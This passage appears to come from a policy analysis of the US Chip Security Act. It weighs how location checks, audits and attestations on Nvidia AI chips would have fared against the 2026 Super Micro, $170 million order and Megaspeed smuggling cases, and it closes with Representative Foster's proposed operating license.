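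The objection is stronger in the longer term, because the checks might not start until January 2028, and Chinese chips could be better and more plentiful by then. Some customers may also need chips only to run finished AI models, which is often less demanding than training new ones. The bill's waiver is meant for a market where foreign chips have become a real alternative.

CSIS also expects openings for chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, but it does not name a product that could replace Nvidia's. The bill might also cover some of these companies' chips. For example, a powerful AI chip designed in Israel and made by TSMC could fall under US controls through the foreign direct product rule, and could then need the same location checks.

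Opponents and supporters of the bill both made the competition argument to Congress in 2026. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the tech industry opposed all three chip bills in August. Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders that month asking them to keep the bills in the final defense bill. Their letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (Foundation for American Innovation), argues that advanced computing brings "enormous economic advantages" that the country should not trade away. The groups were more concerned about China's AI and military than about lost chip sales.

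The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, had other priorities. The first request in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was to remove limits on defense contractors' stock buybacks.

### Whether verified chips would get licenses more easily

Supporters reply that location checks would help American companies sell more chips. ASF and GeoComply argue that BIS must now either restrict exports broadly, which encourages other countries to invest in Chinese technology, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. If BIS could verify where chips were, it could approve sales that would otherwise be too risky.

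The November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries strengthens this argument. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company, if the seller reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a license for a server that an American competitor in the same city can buy without one. The Malaysian company would have a good reason to accept a location check if doing so could earn it a similar exception.

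The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 included a statement that security mechanisms may help detect smuggling and so allow "streamlined and larger shipments" for more international partners, according to congress.wiki. The July 2025 U.S. House draft repeated it. The statement gave buyers no rights, and the June 2026 text leaves it out.

Under the June text, Commerce would report "any recommendations" for changing export controls to allow more flexibility in where verified chips can go. It would do the same in its later reports on enhancements. Commerce would not have to recommend any changes or act on those it did recommend. The passage concerns which countries can receive chips and does not mention faster license decisions.

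Foreign buyers would therefore have to accept a duty in return for a benefit they might not receive. Congress could make the exchange fairer by setting a deadline for license decisions on verified chips, or by exempting reliable buyers that pass the checks. BIS could do either without waiting for the bill.

CSIS proposes a voluntary version, in which companies that agree to verification get American technology on easier terms. This offer would have had little value to buyers in Malaysia when sales there needed no license. Many of those buyers now need a license, so honest companies would have a reason to volunteer, and BIS could look more closely at the applicants that refused.

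## Which smuggling cases the checks would catch

Three cases from 2026 offer a test of the bill: the servers diverted from the manufacturer Super Micro, a $170 million order that fell through, and the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. All three began before any rule existed, so this section assumes a rule under which every chip must answer a landmark server within 30 days of delivery and weekly after that, with an audit or an attestation once a year. The bill sets none of these intervals, and if Commerce chose longer ones, the checks would raise alarms later.

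### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The charges against both men remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant.

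The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered the servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

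Most headlines cite the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specify only one diverted amount, at least $510 million of servers from late April to mid-May 2025. That would buy roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power that Epoch AI used for these servers.

A timed signal would have raised an alarm only when the chips missed their first deadline. For servers delivered in mid-May 2025, that deadline would have fallen in mid-June, about two months before Super Micro's own audit in August and about six months before the Commerce Department's inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates to December. If the diversion began with the first orders in 2024, the first alarm could have come that year.

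Company-1 could have said that the servers were not responding because they were in storage. The replicas in its warehouses were allegedly meant to make it look as if the servers were there. An inspector would therefore have had to respond to the alarm by testing some of the stored machines.

Audits without that step were already in use. In late 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers (Fortune 2025, citing a report based on one person close to the Commerce Department). The alleged burst of diversion came the following spring. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, whereas the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. The replicas support that argument, because someone had to prepare them before the inspectors arrived.

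An attestation from Company-1 would probably have been useless, because prosecutors allege that its executives and the defendants were already producing false records to make it appear to be the end user. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce could have refused to accept the attestation, but any protection would then have come from the check that replaced it.

The pace of the alleged scheme is a problem even for the network check. At its height, the scheme sent more than half a billion dollars of servers to China in less than the 30 days allowed for a first reply. Commerce could limit such losses by allowing a new buyer a second delivery only after the chips in the first had replied from the right place.

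### The $170 million order

The second case also dates from March 2026 but is separate from the first, and no chips reached China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a California company in October 2023, supposedly for a firm in Thailand, and 600 of them contained a controlled chip. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. Prosecutors allege that he and two others, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, intended to send them there. The release describes only charges, and all three are presumed innocent.

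English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. When he asked the seller to add Kelly and Zheng to an email about its compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that the email included nobody from the Thai firm. In February the chip's manufacturer tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April with an order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that failed too.

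The bill's checks would not have flagged this case, because they start only when a chip goes abroad. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the charges show that its "due diligence process works well". The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off law enforcement.

The case is good evidence that checks before a sale can stop a careless buyer, but weaker evidence that they stop most buyers, since a smuggler who passes them is less likely to end up in court. A June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Nvidia, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, cites press reports that chips reached the Chinese company Alibaba through a Thai firm called OBON. If those reports are right, another Thai buyer did get its chips.

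If the seller had shipped English's order, a network check would have been the next chance to catch it. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from the nearest part of China, so a landmark server there could have confirmed that any chip replying within 5 milliseconds was outside China. If the ordered servers had arrived in February 2024 and gone straight on to China, they would have missed their deadline in March.

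Signed certificates, by contrast, gave no protection. English allegedly signed false ones for both orders, and questions from the seller and the manufacturer stopped the first order. The bill would not have helped warn other sellers either, because Commerce's optional record would list chips that had gone abroad and so would not have included English's failed order.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023. It quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of the sanctioned Chinese server maker Inspur, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Investigators suspect that some then went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

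The official steps in the table come from AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia's accounts of its visits come from The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* and Crypto News Navigator. The Malaysian import figure is Bloomberg's, cited in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

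| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce starts to investigate after its own monitoring raises concerns |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Federal agents inspect the company and interview Alice Huang, the executive later linked to Nvidia's chief |
| October 2025 | Nvidia says a new visit found "no evidence of diversion" and a small commercial cloud |
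| November 2025 | Nvidia says the chips are where they should be. Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 more, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia |
| December 2025 | Press reports say Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers. Nvidia says it also inspected warehouses |
| November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice departments confirm a criminal investigation |

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors linked this case to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei Shao, alongside Liaw and Chang. It alleges that they diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics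 executive.

Much of the dispute is about how many chips Megaspeed had and where it kept them. US officials noticed that it had imported more chips than its known data centers could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia would not say whether the chips it found in warehouses accounted for the difference. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that two of the eight data-center operators Nvidia said it had visited had no Megaspeed hardware, and that Nvidia had undercounted the chips sold through its partners by 50,000.

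A timed signal would have separated the chips that were running in Malaysia and Indonesia from the rest. Most of the Blackwell chips had arrived by about June 2025, so any that were not running would have missed their deadline in July, five months before the press reported the shortfall. Commerce had already been suspicious for a year, but the signal would have given BIS a list of the chips that had not replied, and BIS could have told Megaspeed to present them.

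An audit would have worked only with a complete list of the chips. If the inspectors had picked their sample from records that left out 50,000 chips, they could have found every chip they looked for and learned nothing about the omitted ones. Commerce could correct such a list by using its power under the bill to demand information from server makers and distributors as well as Nvidia.

Megaspeed told the New York Times that it complied fully with US export rules, and it would probably have said the same in an attestation. But if the attestation were false, prosecutors could charge the company with breaking the Chip Security Act without having to prove who moved each server.

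All three methods could also have found nothing wrong at Megaspeed if its chips never left Southeast Asia. The New York Times found that the chips appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to Reuters' Cherney. Whether that was lawful depends largely on who owned Megaspeed, which the speed of a chip's reply cannot show. Nvidia says Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, while Senator Tom Cotton called it a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned company in an October 2025 letter.

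### What the checks would miss

Remote use is probably the largest gap in the checks. When a Chinese company rents a server in Johor from its lawful owner, the chip replies quickly, an inspector finds it in place, and the owner can truthfully attest to controlling it. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together supply almost half of China's AI computing power, but that figure doesn't show how much comes from rental alone. Warren's letter quotes Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, as saying that China drove more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through both illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

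If better checks stop companies from buying smuggled servers, some may rent legal ones abroad instead. That would still be some gain for the United States, because a server smuggled into Shenzhen is hard to recover, while a company renting out servers in Malaysia can end a contract if the rules change, as they did with BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

The bill would also do nothing to find chips exported before the rule took effect, including those in all the servers in the Super Micro case. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median estimate of the 2025 rate, another 560,000 would reach China before a rule that took effect in January 2028.

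Smugglers could also come to prefer older chips that are lawfully abroad. A smuggler who sent one to China after the rule began would have no reason to install the required mechanism, and BIS would have no earlier replies from the chip, so it couldn't notice that they had stopped. This gap should shrink as the older chips wear out or become obsolete.

The checks would also add little for chips sold lawfully to China, because a location in China does not show whether the licensed buyer still has them. This gap is small so far. BIS has licensed almost 880,000 such chips, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November 2026.

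Nobody has published an estimate of how many chips never connect to an outside network. BIS could notice that these chips weren't reporting their location only if it had a record of them, and a missing report would not indicate smuggling if the site had permission to stay offline. Audits of such sites would have to test the chips themselves, because in some past schemes smugglers removed chips from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware.

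### What happens after an alarm

A failed check would not stop a chip from working. BIS would have to ask the owner for an explanation, perhaps send one of its few officers abroad, and then build a case. That can take years. Commerce began to look at Megaspeed in 2024, and the indictment that mentions the company came in December 2026. If chips did go to China, their users have had them all that time.

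An early alarm helps mainly because it can stop the next delivery. Company-1's purchases averaged about $100 million a month over two years. If the seller had stopped after two months, Company-1 would have received about $200 million of servers instead of $2.5 billion. If the first alarm had come from an audit after a year, the total would have been about $1.25 billion. These estimates are rough because the real orders were uneven, but they show why the speed of the first check matters more than its precision.

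Location checks could also spare honest buyers from broad restrictions. Days after the Super Micro indictment, senators sent Commerce a letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), urging it to consider pausing all active licenses for Nvidia's advanced chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. If BIS could tell which buyers' chips had stopped replying to the checks, it could act against those buyers instead of a whole region.

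Prosecution is a less certain remedy. Sun awaits sentencing in September 2027, but Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges. A smuggler who stays outside the United States may never face the bill's penalties, and whoever has the servers can still use them.

### Foster's operating license

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. The new bill would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. The summary does not specify who would issue the license, how long it would last or what "connect" means. An unlicensed chip might still run offline if "connect" refers to the internet, but it would be of little use for training a large model if the word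 refers to other chips in a cluster.

An operating license would let the chip enforce the rule without waiting for an investigation. If the servers in the Super Micro case had needed a license to start, their buyers in China would have paid for machines that did not work. Fewer people would buy smuggled chips, and smugglers would earn less. A license could also deal with chips that never contact a landmark server, since they could no longer keep running without making contact.

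Location checks would not catch every case. They would not affect chips already in China, because the owners would refuse any update that added the checks. A data center in Johor with a valid license could still rent its servers to a Chinese company, unless the license also limited who could use them and someone verified compliance.

A mistake would do much more harm. If licenses depended on the network check, an honest data center that kept failing it could stop working, rather than just having to answer questions. A thief who copied the secret key used to sign the licenses could also license smuggled chips. Licenses that needed renewal would come close to the kill switch that Nvidia warned about, and foreign buyers would have better reason to fear them than a location check.

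A shorter license would stop smuggled chips sooner but make honest owners more vulnerable to network failures. If chips had to renew their licenses every day, a smuggled chip would soon stop working, but a two-day network failure would also shut down an honest data center. A yearly license would protect honest owners from short failures but let a smuggler use a chip in China for up to a year.

A one-time license, required when the owner first switched on a chip at the approved site, would avoid most of the danger to honest owners because nobody could withdraw it later. It would have disabled servers that went to China before they were installed, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. But a front company could activate its servers in Malaysia and ship them to China the next day, so BIS would still need regular location checks or audits to detect the move.
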